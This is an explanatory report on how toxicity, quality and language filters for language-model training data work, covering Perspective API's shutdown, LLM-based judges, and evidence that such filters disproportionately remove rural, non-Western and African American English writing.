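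Scoring a page by its highest-scoring piece makes long pages more likely to be removed, much as the C4 word list does. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, a harmless page of 20 pieces has a 33% chance of removal (1 − 0.98^20). Averaging the scores avoids this, but a long, otherwise harmless page can then pass the filter with one vicious paragraph in it.

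### What happens when Perspective closes

Perspective still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests from new users after February and won't help existing users move to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

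Older results were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used a later version to rescore the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of toxic output. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Two developers who removed everything scoring above 0.5 in different years may therefore have used quite different filters.

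After the closure, researchers won't be able to repeat, even approximately, any study that needs new scores. They can still train models on filtered corpora that developers have published, but they won't be able to apply the same filter to another corpus or grade a new model on the old scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which should help people check benchmark results. The archive will help less with studies of pretraining filters, because it covers toxicity datasets and benchmarks rather than whole web corpora.

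The obvious replacements for Perspective have their own problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with fixed versions, which at least let others run the same filter later.

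### Language models as judges

Newer filters use a large language model to read a page and decide whether it promotes harm or only discusses it. Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort pages into safe, "topical" and toxic. For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic. They apply these categories to five subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. They count clinical resources on sexual health as topical, so the filter should keep the nurse's page.

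Among the 491 expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It missed far fewer toxic pages than Perspective did, but the comparison favours GPT-4o because the team had refined its instructions to do well on this set. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3%, so a developer who switches models has to test the instructions again.

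To build a filter that could run on much more text, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label three million pages and trained a small model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) at once. Of the test pages it flagged, 88% were labeled toxic (its precision), and it flagged 81% of all the test pages labeled toxic (its recall). GPT-4o supplied these labels too, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o and don't account for its mistakes.

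HarmFormer detected sexual content with 92% precision and 88% recall, but hate and violence with only 59% precision and 44% recall. Most of its false positives were pages that reported hateful or violent incidents without endorsing them, and GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages. A better judge may reduce these errors, but reporting is hard to distinguish from endorsement even when the judge has the whole article.

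GPT-4o's labels also provide a rough check on the C4 word list. The model labelled 4.1% of the sampled Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4. The share of toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, but the share of toxic pages about hate and violence rose slightly, from 0.2% to 0.3%. C4's other cleaning rules also affected these shares, but the pattern is consistent with a list made up mostly of sexual words.

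*Safety Pretraining* (2025) first trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by human experts, then refined its filter with 600,000 more samples that had safety scores. It scored text by two methods and used the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible, but this can also flag more harmless text. If each method wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages and their mistakes are independent, the combination wrongly flags almost 4%.

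### False positives in a million pages

A filter with a low error rate can still remove more harmless pages than toxic ones, because most pages are harmless. Suppose a crawl has a million pages and 2% of them, or 20,000, are toxic. A filter that catches 80% of the toxic pages removes 16,000 of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other 980,000 pages, it also removes 19,600 harmless ones.

Lowering the threshold catches more toxic pages but worsens this imbalance. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible error rates.

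| Threshold | Toxic pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Toxic pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Toxic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.3% | 10,000 | 2,940 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 16,000 | 19,600 | 0.4% |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 19,000 | 98,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes 3,000 more toxic pages and 78,400 more harmless ones, about 26 harmless pages for each toxic page. A developer with plenty of text might accept that. But filters don't make mistakes at random, as HarmFormer's trouble with news reports illustrates, so a small overall loss can remove a large share of the writing on one subject. If the losses were random, a large corpus could lose 2%, or even 10%, of its harmless pages with little damage.

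The same arithmetic applies to Perspective scores. If a score s were an exact probability for a collection in which half the text is toxic, the probability for a crawl with a toxic share b would be

P(toxic) = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

If 2% of the pages in a web crawl are toxic (b = 2%), a page scoring 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, and a page scoring 0.9 has a 16% chance. Real scores are less exact, but a page in a web crawl can clearly score above a threshold of 0.5 without being more likely toxic than not.

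Published precision figures need a similar adjustment, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of toxic text than the web does. Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, 31% of them toxic. It had 64% precision and 84% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless texts. If only 2% of the texts were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%. Precision on ordinary web pages should be higher, because they are probably easier to judge than texts chosen to test a moderation system, but it can't be calculated from this test result.

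### Languages other than English

Developers working in languages other than English have fewer tools, and word lists, the simplest filters, cover the most languages. Shutterstock's list covers 27 languages, and *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor, has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers merged lists from around the web and still want native speakers to review them. Developers who don't know a language therefore can't easily tell which entries are everyday words.

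Site lists also have gaps. UT1 contains some Japanese sites but misses too many, so the Japanese corpus also uses its own rules.

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores aren't consistent across them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. Another study found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A developer who used one threshold for English, Hindi and German would keep some Hindi abuse and delete some harmless German. Detoxify covers only seven languages, and Mendu and colleagues trained and tested HarmFormer only on English.

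Language-model judges may be easier to extend to new languages, because a developer can ask for ratings of text in any language the model reads well. *Tucano 2 Cool* did this with a Qwen model for its Portuguese corpus. The definition of harm may still need to change from place to place. For example, Mendu and colleagues point out that a page recommending head massages could offend people in cultures that regard the head as sacred.

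## Whose writing do popularity filters leave out?

Developers who keep pages with three upvotes on Reddit, or pages that Wikipedia cites, leave the choice to Reddit voters or Wikipedia editors, and neither group closely resembles the general public.

### Who votes and who edits

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes Reddit's users as mostly male, young and liberal. According to a draft of the paper, 71% of Reddit users were men in 2016, when users were still voting on links that ended up in WebText. That year, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. These figures seem to come from a Pew Research Center study of news on Reddit, so they may describe only the users who got news there.

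Reddit has grown since then. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that 26% of US adults used it in the first half of 2025, up from 18% in 2021. About 40% of adults with a college degree used Reddit, compared with 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Men were still more likely to use it than women, and Democrats more likely than Republicans. Roughly half of adults under 30 used it, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025).

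These surveys only roughly show who votes. Pew asked Americans whether they ever use the site, so its figures include people who read but never vote, and omit users in other countries.

Wikipedia's editors are a smaller group, and a larger share of them are men. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report more than 600,000 account holders who had edited in the previous 30 days, 45% of them on the English edition. The latest published survey of editors was run in March and April 2024, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* page. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) gives the Foundation's worldwide results as 80% men, 14% women and 5% gender diverse (people could pick more than one answer). In the United States, 16 to 18% were women. The share of women was 8.5% in the *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011), so it has probably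 risen, although the surveys are voluntary and women may answer at a different rate from men.

In 2011, about 13% of editors were under 17. That year, the United States had 20% of editors, Germany 12% and Russia 7%. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used evidence of this kind to argue that an enormous web corpus can still represent a narrow range of people. Some people have no internet access, some leave sites where other users harass them, and some write in places that developers don't collect from. Those who remain are disproportionately young and from richer countries, and a model trained on their text over-represents their views.

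### Voters are not authors

The argument about Reddit is incomplete, because voters mostly choose other people's writing. If a 22-year-old man in Ohio upvotes a BBC report by a 55-year-old woman in London, the corpus gains her writing, not his. Wikipedia's editors did write the articles that developers use as training text or as a reference corpus. But when Meta used Wikipedia's citations to filter pages for LLaMA, it relied on the editors' choices of other people's work, much as Reddit-based filters rely on votes.

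Reddit's voters largely chose professional journalism. In OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText, Gururangan and colleagues found that the BBC and the Guardian each supplied 1.5% of the documents, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. The top 1% of websites supplied 75% of all documents. Racial minorities are also underrepresented among journalists. In 2018, they made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff.

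The demographics of Reddit's voters don't directly determine which people the filtered text mentions. Reddit's users are mostly men, but filters that imitate WebText remove mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women.

The voters' interests may matter more than their identities. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, quotes research finding that Wikipedia articles on sports, games and mathematics draw relatively more men, while articles on medicine, broadcasting and entertainment draw relatively more women. If Reddit's voters differ in similar ways, a mostly male group of voters would shift the corpus towards some subjects even if they ignored who wrote the pages.

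### Scoring school newspapers

Few web pages include information about their authors, so it is hard to check whose writing a filter removes. Gururangan and colleagues used newspapers from US high schools, because a school's ZIP code gives some idea of its students' families. They collected articles from 2010 to 2019 from schools that shared a website template, and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

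They then rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from OpenAI's description, using OpenWebText in place of WebText. On text outside its training data, the classifier distinguished the trusted collections from ordinary web pages 92% of the time. They used it to score every school article from 0 to 1.

Subject and style had large effects on the score. The team ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Pieces about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "you" or similar pronouns lowered the score by 5.

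Two of the paper's examples show how widely scores for student articles can vary. A news item about Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. A chatty interview with a graduating student, who advises younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work, scored 0.001. Under the random selection method OpenAI used for GPT-3, the Nike item would have a 91% chance of staying in the corpus and the interview a 0.2% chance.

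To look at social background, the team averaged the scores for each school and ran another regression on the 968 schools with suitable data. Leaving out three terms that were not statistically significant, the result was

average score = 0.076 − 0.069 R + 0.059 D + 0.010 log₂ H + 0.006 log₂ N + 0.015 P + …

R is the rural share of the county's population, D is the share of adults in the ZIP code with a college degree, H is the median home value, N is the number of students, and P is 1 for a public school and 0 for a private one. In the log₂ terms, each doubling adds the same amount, so doubling home values raises the average score by one point. Raising the share of graduates by 17 percentage points or lowering the rural share by about 14 has the same effect.

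Each of these effects is small, but they tend to occur together. One public school might have 400 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Another might have 1,600 students and be in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the equation puts the urban school's average about 12 points higher. Under GPT-3's lottery, an article scoring 0.36 would have a 1.2% chance of being kept, twice the 0.6% chance for an article scoring 0.24, though the filter would discard nearly all articles with either score.

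All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools in poor areas must score higher than urban schools in rich ones. Gururangan and colleagues reply that the classifier's only input is the words, so any link with house prices or degrees is notable. That seems right, but the regression on schools didn't include the articles' subjects or lengths. Students in richer areas might score higher because they write more about national politics, write longer articles, or use more formal prose, and the study can't separate these explanations.

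The link with wealth is also the least robust result. When the team added each school's racial make-up, home values were no longer statistically significant. When it instead added the county's Republican vote in 2016, neither home values nor the rural share was significant. Adult education and school size stayed significant in every version. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, but they don't measure the dialect used in a school's newspaper.

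### Other ideas of quality

A defender of the classifier could answer that students in richer or better-educated places write better articles. Gururangan and colleagues didn't have people grade those articles, but they compared the classifier's scores with three other judgements of quality.

In one comparison, filter scores were statistically indistinguishable between about 9,900 articles from news sites with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from sites with a poor one. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93, which would give it about a 54% chance of passing GPT-3's randomized filter.

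The team also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. The classifier gave much higher scores than the rest to essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they really are. It gave low scores to essays on whether to travel in a group, perhaps because that question invites personal stories.

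Similarly, the classifier scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below Pulitzer-winning fiction and nonfiction, and below a collection of self-published novels.

None of these is a neutral standard. About 84% of Pulitzer winners up to 2016 were white, for example, and the same share were men. OpenAI also didn't design the classifier to check facts or mark essays. But the results weaken the defence that the classifier simply gives high scores to good writing. It mostly detects subject and genre, and a poem's vocabulary seems a poor reason to rate it below a news report.

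### Ten million websites

School newspapers are a small and unusual part of the web. *AboutMe* covers much more of it, using the pages where website owners describe themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million sites with such a page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. They used software to extract each owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role. They picked one other page at random from each site and tested ten filters on those pages.

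Four of the filters were GPT-3-style quality classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text. Another scored pages by how predictable their wording was to a model trained on Wikipedia. One was a set of simple rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model, and the remaining four were programs that identify English.

For each quality classifier, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and recorded which groups lost the largest share of their pages. In a separate test, they kept only the highest-scoring 10%. A classifier that treated all occupations alike would remove about 10% of each group's pages in the first test and keep about 10% in the second. The table gives the three most extreme roles in each case.

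| Examples of good text | Roles that lost most when the bottom 10% went | Roles that kept most when only the top 10% stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24%, real estate agent 23% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37%, game designer 36% |
| Reddit links (as for the Pile) | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27%, realtor 26% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39%, data scientist 35% |
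| Pages that Wikipedia cites (as for LLaMA) | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, crafter 24% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30%, co-writer 30% |
| Wikipedia articles | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20%, "momma" 20% | Laureate 35%, soprano 33%, conductor 32% |

A few of the 780 roles compared would look extreme by chance. But the data included about 1,700 home inspectors, and chance alone would rarely move a group that large more than two percentage points from 10%.

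The pages each classifier kept closely matched its reference corpus. The classifier trained on Reddit links as examples of good text kept pages by people who make games and software, while the one trained on Wikipedia articles kept pages by classical musicians. The Reddit-trained classifier kept 32% of pages from news and media sites in the stricter test and removed 20% of pages from real estate sites in the milder one. The researchers conclude that these classifiers partly filter by subject matter.

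Scores were also weakly related to the writer's social class. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations got higher scores from all four classifiers, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Pay was not significantly related to any classifier's scores.

In the stricter test, the classifier with GPT-3's mix of examples kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better. Part of the gap arises because many organisations are businesses listing products, but individuals usually scored higher even among sites on the same topic.

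Gopher's rules removed the largest share of pages in subjects that people present mainly through pictures. They removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 42% of pages by jewelry designers, but only 19% of pages from law firms. Pages were often rejected for having fewer than 50 words. A jeweler's page, for example, may contain only photographs and a price list.

Location affected the quality classifiers' scores much less than topic did. Another set of regressions measured both effects in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores). With Reddit links as the examples, a news site scored 0.77 above an otherwise similar art site, while the largest gap between continents was 0.11. With GPT-3's mix, the estimated score for a US site was slightly lower than for an otherwise similar African one. These comparisons hold topic and length fixed, so they don't rule out losses for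 regions whose websites concentrate on low-scoring topics.

### English from outside the usual countries

The larger regional differences came from the programs that identify English. Developers set different thresholds for the English score: 0.5 for LLaMA, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4. In *AboutMe*, the widely used program CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. All four programs also gave sites in Asia the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

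Some of the paragraphs that language identification programs marked as not English were plain English with many names of local people, places or products. These programs learn which letter and word patterns are typical of English, and a sentence full of Vietnamese street names has few of them.

Other pages did contain two languages. Developers usually score a whole page at once, and some language identification programs assume that each page has only one language. If a guesthouse in Osaka describes its rooms in English and repeats the description in Japanese underneath, the Japanese half lowers the page's English score, and a developer with a strict threshold would discard both halves. Scoring each paragraph separately would save the English text, but it would take more computing and leave some pages incomplete.

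The study probably understates the loss. Its software worked best on English, so the researchers first dropped every page that scored 0.5 or less on fastText, another of the four programs. This excluded the English pages that such programs handle worst.

### The case for filtering anyway

Developers can reasonably argue in their defence that most of what these filters remove is spam, menus and repeated legal text, and that no corpus can include everything. Gururangan and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the unfiltered web as full of boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech, and agree that some selection is inevitable because nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write.

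The school newspapers partly answer the point about spam. Students wrote those articles for real readers, so the ones that scored low weren't spam. But the study doesn't measure how much of the text that GPT-3's filter removed from Common Crawl was ordinary writing of this kind. If 95% of the removed text was spam, the other 5% could still come disproportionately from rural schools, and a developer might accept that loss to remove the spam.

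*AboutMe* uses real web pages, but some of the pages the filters remove may be ones a developer wants to remove. Home inspectors and estate agents, for example, often publish near-identical sales pages. The researchers looked at 20 random pages from topics with heavy losses and found that low-scoring ones often listed product names and specifications. Neither study had readers judge a large sample of removed pages, which would be needed to settle how much good writing the filters discard. *AboutMe* also points out that people who never agreed to the use of their work may prefer to be left out.

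The argument that selection is unavoidable is weaker. The need to remove spam justifies having some filter, but it doesn't determine which reference corpus to use, and that choice affects whose pages are removed. The four classifiers in the table had the same design and removed the same share of pages overall, but they removed the largest shares from different groups of people. For example, changing the reference corpus from Wikipedia's articles to the pages Wikipedia cites removes more pages by quilters and fewer by wedding planners.

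Both studies tested filters from models and corpora released between 2019 and 2023. The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM were trained on different material, so the percentages above don't apply to them. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gives high scores to text on school subjects, so a home inspector's page would probably score low again. DataComp-LM's examples of good text included informal explanations from Reddit's ELI5 forum, so its classifier might give higher scores to chatty writing that the GPT-3 classifier scored low. These are guesses, but researchers could test them fairly easily because the *AboutMe* pages and both classifiers are public.

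## Do filters remove African American English more than other English?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Speakers may leave out "is" ("she at the library"), use "be" for habits ("he be driving"), or put two negatives in one clause ("I ain't bothering nobody"). *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak AAE, or about one in ten Americans. Many of them use it only some of the time, and some people who aren't Black speak it too.

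None of these constructions is rude. Toxicity filters can still penalise AAE, because they respond mostly to words, and some words that are offensive in other varieties of English are harmless in AAE.

### Why a classifier may mark a dialect as toxic

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the mainstream version 6%. A greeting containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%.

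Classifiers learn toxicity scores from labels supplied by people who usually see a comment with no information about who wrote it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with the labeled data. Crowd workers who don't know AAE mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words associated with them appear more often in toxic examples than in ordinary writing.

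The way researchers collect examples can add to the problem. One of the Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues studied began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Such a search would find AAE tweets that use a reclaimed slur but miss most AAE tweets about homework or the weather.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate AAE posts as more racist. The annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of AAE, which the researchers hadn't expected.

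### False positives on Twitter

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

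They then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets not used in training. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier labeled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "White-aligned" English (the detector's category for words typical of white Americans). The second wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

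A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The first classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned tweets. Annotators had marked most of that dataset as offensive, including an even larger share of its AAE tweets, so a classifier could get most AAE tweets right by labeling nearly all of them offensive.

These results depend on the dialect detector, but Sap and colleagues also had tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race. Tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive as tweets by white people. The researchers assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that testing this would require close knowledge of each group's norms about swearing. Almost all the correlations with AAE remained when they removed any single word, but the weak correlation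 between AAE and the label "hateful" in the larger set mostly disappeared when they removed one reclaimed slur.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested an open classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw's competition, which also supplied the examples for Dolma's toxicity filters. The classifier gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 tweets in mainstream English. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless when calculating false positives, so the error rates are too high for both groups, and some of the gap between them could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

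The evidence about Perspective is more mixed. In the two hate-speech datasets, its scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE. In 100,000 random tweets the correlation was only 0.06, and for self-reported African American authors it was 0.04. Web pages probably resemble random tweets more than tweets chosen for containing slurs, so the gap in a crawl may be much smaller than the two example sentences suggest. But a gap can matter for filtering even when the correlation is tiny. If one text in ten is in AAE, and a classifier flags 10% of those and 5% of the rest, AAE is twice as likely to be flagged, yet the correlation is only about 0.07.

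Developers can reduce the bias and still use classifiers. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to find toxic text while ignoring signs of AAE. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE with very little loss of accuracy.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

If annotators mistake AAE for abuse, telling them a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race should change their ratings. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of paid crowd workers, and five workers in each group rated each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect that the detector had assigned to it, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

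When workers saw only an AAE tweet and were asked whether it could offend anyone, 42.5% of their answers were "yes". The share was 33.1% among workers who knew the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those who knew its author's likely race. If "maybe" counts as half a "yes", the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. Workers were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, and on that question only the information about race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

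This is good evidence that some of the toxicity in the labels comes from missing context, but it doesn't show that all of the drop was a correction. The instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, so some may have followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The method would also be hard to use on a web crawl, because pages seldom identify the author's dialect or race and software would have to guess.

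### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4's blocklist involves no annotators or training, but it includes a reclaimed slur common in AAE, so it can also remove AAE more than other English. Dodge and colleagues measured this by running the 2016 dialect detector on C4 with and without the blocklist and assigning each document to the most probable of four varieties.

| Variety assigned by the detector | Share of documents the blocklist removed |
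|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

By this measure, a document in AAE was almost seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. After filtering, the detector assigned 97.8% of C4 to White-aligned English, 0.09% to Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% to AAE.

C4's blocklist removes African American English (AAE) at about five times the overall rate. Deas and colleagues repeated an earlier count of AAE documents with the same detector and found 447,032 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. By the published totals, the loss for the whole corpus is 7.6%. The rate for White-aligned English should be almost the same, because it makes up nearly all of C4. The exact percentages are a little uncertain, but the differences are too small to affect the comparison.

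### AAE in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues looked for AAE, which they call African American Language, in 12 mostly English corpora. They used 250-gigabyte samples of the largest corpora. They counted every document for which AAE was the detector's most probable variety. The table gives most of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
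| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 858 | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |

RedPajama-v2, a pool of lightly filtered web text for developers to filter further, has the largest share of AAE. That share is rough, since the count in the table divided by the sample's 176 million documents is nearer 0.4%. FineWeb-Edu has the smallest share, about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb, the corpus it came from. Its classifier selects pages suited to school lessons, which people rarely write in AAE. OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users voted for, has only 858 AAE documents among eight million.

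Comparing these shares with the one in ten Americans who speak AAE exaggerates the effect of filters, because people who speak AAE at home often write mainstream English on a company website or in a news report. C4's blocklist explains little of the gap. Dropping it would restore about 166,000 AAE documents to a corpus of 365 million, and AAE would still be only 0.11% of the total. Earlier steps, such as C4's strict test for English, may also have removed some AAE, but neither study counted AAE before those steps.

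The blocklist also changed which kinds of AAE were left. Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical constructions. A missing "is" or "are" was the most common one in C4 without the blocklist but much rarer in the filtered version. They suggest that the losses may affect some speakers more than others, for instance depending on their region or class.

### What the dialect detector picks out

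Both sets of counts depend on the detector's accuracy. Blodgett and colleagues trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, which they matched to census figures on race and ethnicity so that the detector could learn which words go with which population. It uses the words in a new text to estimate a probability for each of the four varieties.

This method can confuse a dialect with the subjects its speakers tweet about, or with tweeting in general. Among the examples Ghimire prints from Blodgett's collection, the abbreviation "Smh" ("shaking my head") on its own has a 90% probability of being AAE. A cheer for the University of Alabama's football team has a 97.5% probability of being White-aligned, though speakers of any dialect might use it.

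Because web pages differ from tweets, Deas and colleagues hired three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics to check the detector's choices. They asked the speakers whether each of 1,054 texts from C4 contained any recognisable features of AAE.

| Detector's probability that a text is AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
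| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers agreed with the detector less than half the time, and least often where its confidence was highest. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or artists' names. For example, a page that repeats "Lil Wayne" and "free mixtape download" 50 times contains many words typical of AAE tweets but isn't written in AAE.

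The documents in this table total only about 60,000, far fewer than the 280,604 that the study counts as AAE in C4. AAE can be the most probable of the four varieties with a probability of only 0.4 or even 0.3. The speakers checked none of those lower-probability texts, so nobody knows how many are really AAE.

So the 42% that Dodge and colleagues report is the removal rate for documents the detector labels AAE, and the rate for real AAE could be quite different. Suppose the detector labels 100 documents as AAE, 40 of them correctly, and the blocklist removes 42 of the 100. The removal rate for the real AAE in this set is 75% if the blocklist removes 30 of the 40 correctly labeled documents, but 25% if it removes only 10.

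There is some evidence that the true rate for this group is above 42%. In an appendix, Deas and colleagues compare the labelled texts that the blocklist removed with those it left. The speakers found AAE more often in the removed texts, so the list removed real AAE at a higher rate than it removed texts the detector had mistaken for AAE.

But the detector must also miss some AAE, and those misses probably make the measured removal rate too high. The detector and the blocklist both respond to vocabulary, so the same slang can trigger both. If a page about a church supper used AAE grammar but no slang, the detector might well label it White-aligned, and the blocklist would keep it. The removal rate for all AAE on the web could therefore be lower than 42%. It would have to be far lower to match the rate for other English, so Dodge and colleagues are probably right that the blocklist removes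 AAE at a higher rate, but sevenfold is not a reliable estimate of the gap. Nobody seems to have similarly checked the documents labelled Hispanic-aligned, so the 32% figure is even more doubtful.

The AAE shares in the 12 corpora are uncertain for the same reasons. Removing the detector's false alarms could cut the shares by more than half, and adding the AAE it missed would raise them by an unknown amount. Comparisons between corpora are more reliable than the shares themselves if the detector makes similar mistakes in each corpus.

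### Sixteen filters compared

The blocklist is old and crude, so Deas and colleagues also tested 16 model-based filters. Most were quality classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's and a rebuilt version of the Pile's. Others identified English, detected toxic text, or used a large language model to rate each page.

Researchers ran 16 filters on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents that a detector labelled African American English (AAE) and the same number labelled White-aligned, then compared the average scores. Thirteen filters, including the language and toxicity filters, scored the AAE group lower. Not every gap was statistically significant.

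Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is a standard example of mainstream English, and Deas and colleagues don't explain it. The detector's tendency to pick out musicians' names may partly explain it, because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. But Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, because some filters that combined it with other sources were among the 13.

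This test has a more serious weakness than the corpus counts do. It used only documents with at least a 0.8 probability of being AAE, and in that range speakers had confirmed only 23 to 31% of the texts from C4 as AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents in the "AAE" group were not AAE, and the filters may have been scoring lists of song titles, which a quality filter should score low. The study also compared average scores, which don't show how many more documents a developer would lose at a given threshold.

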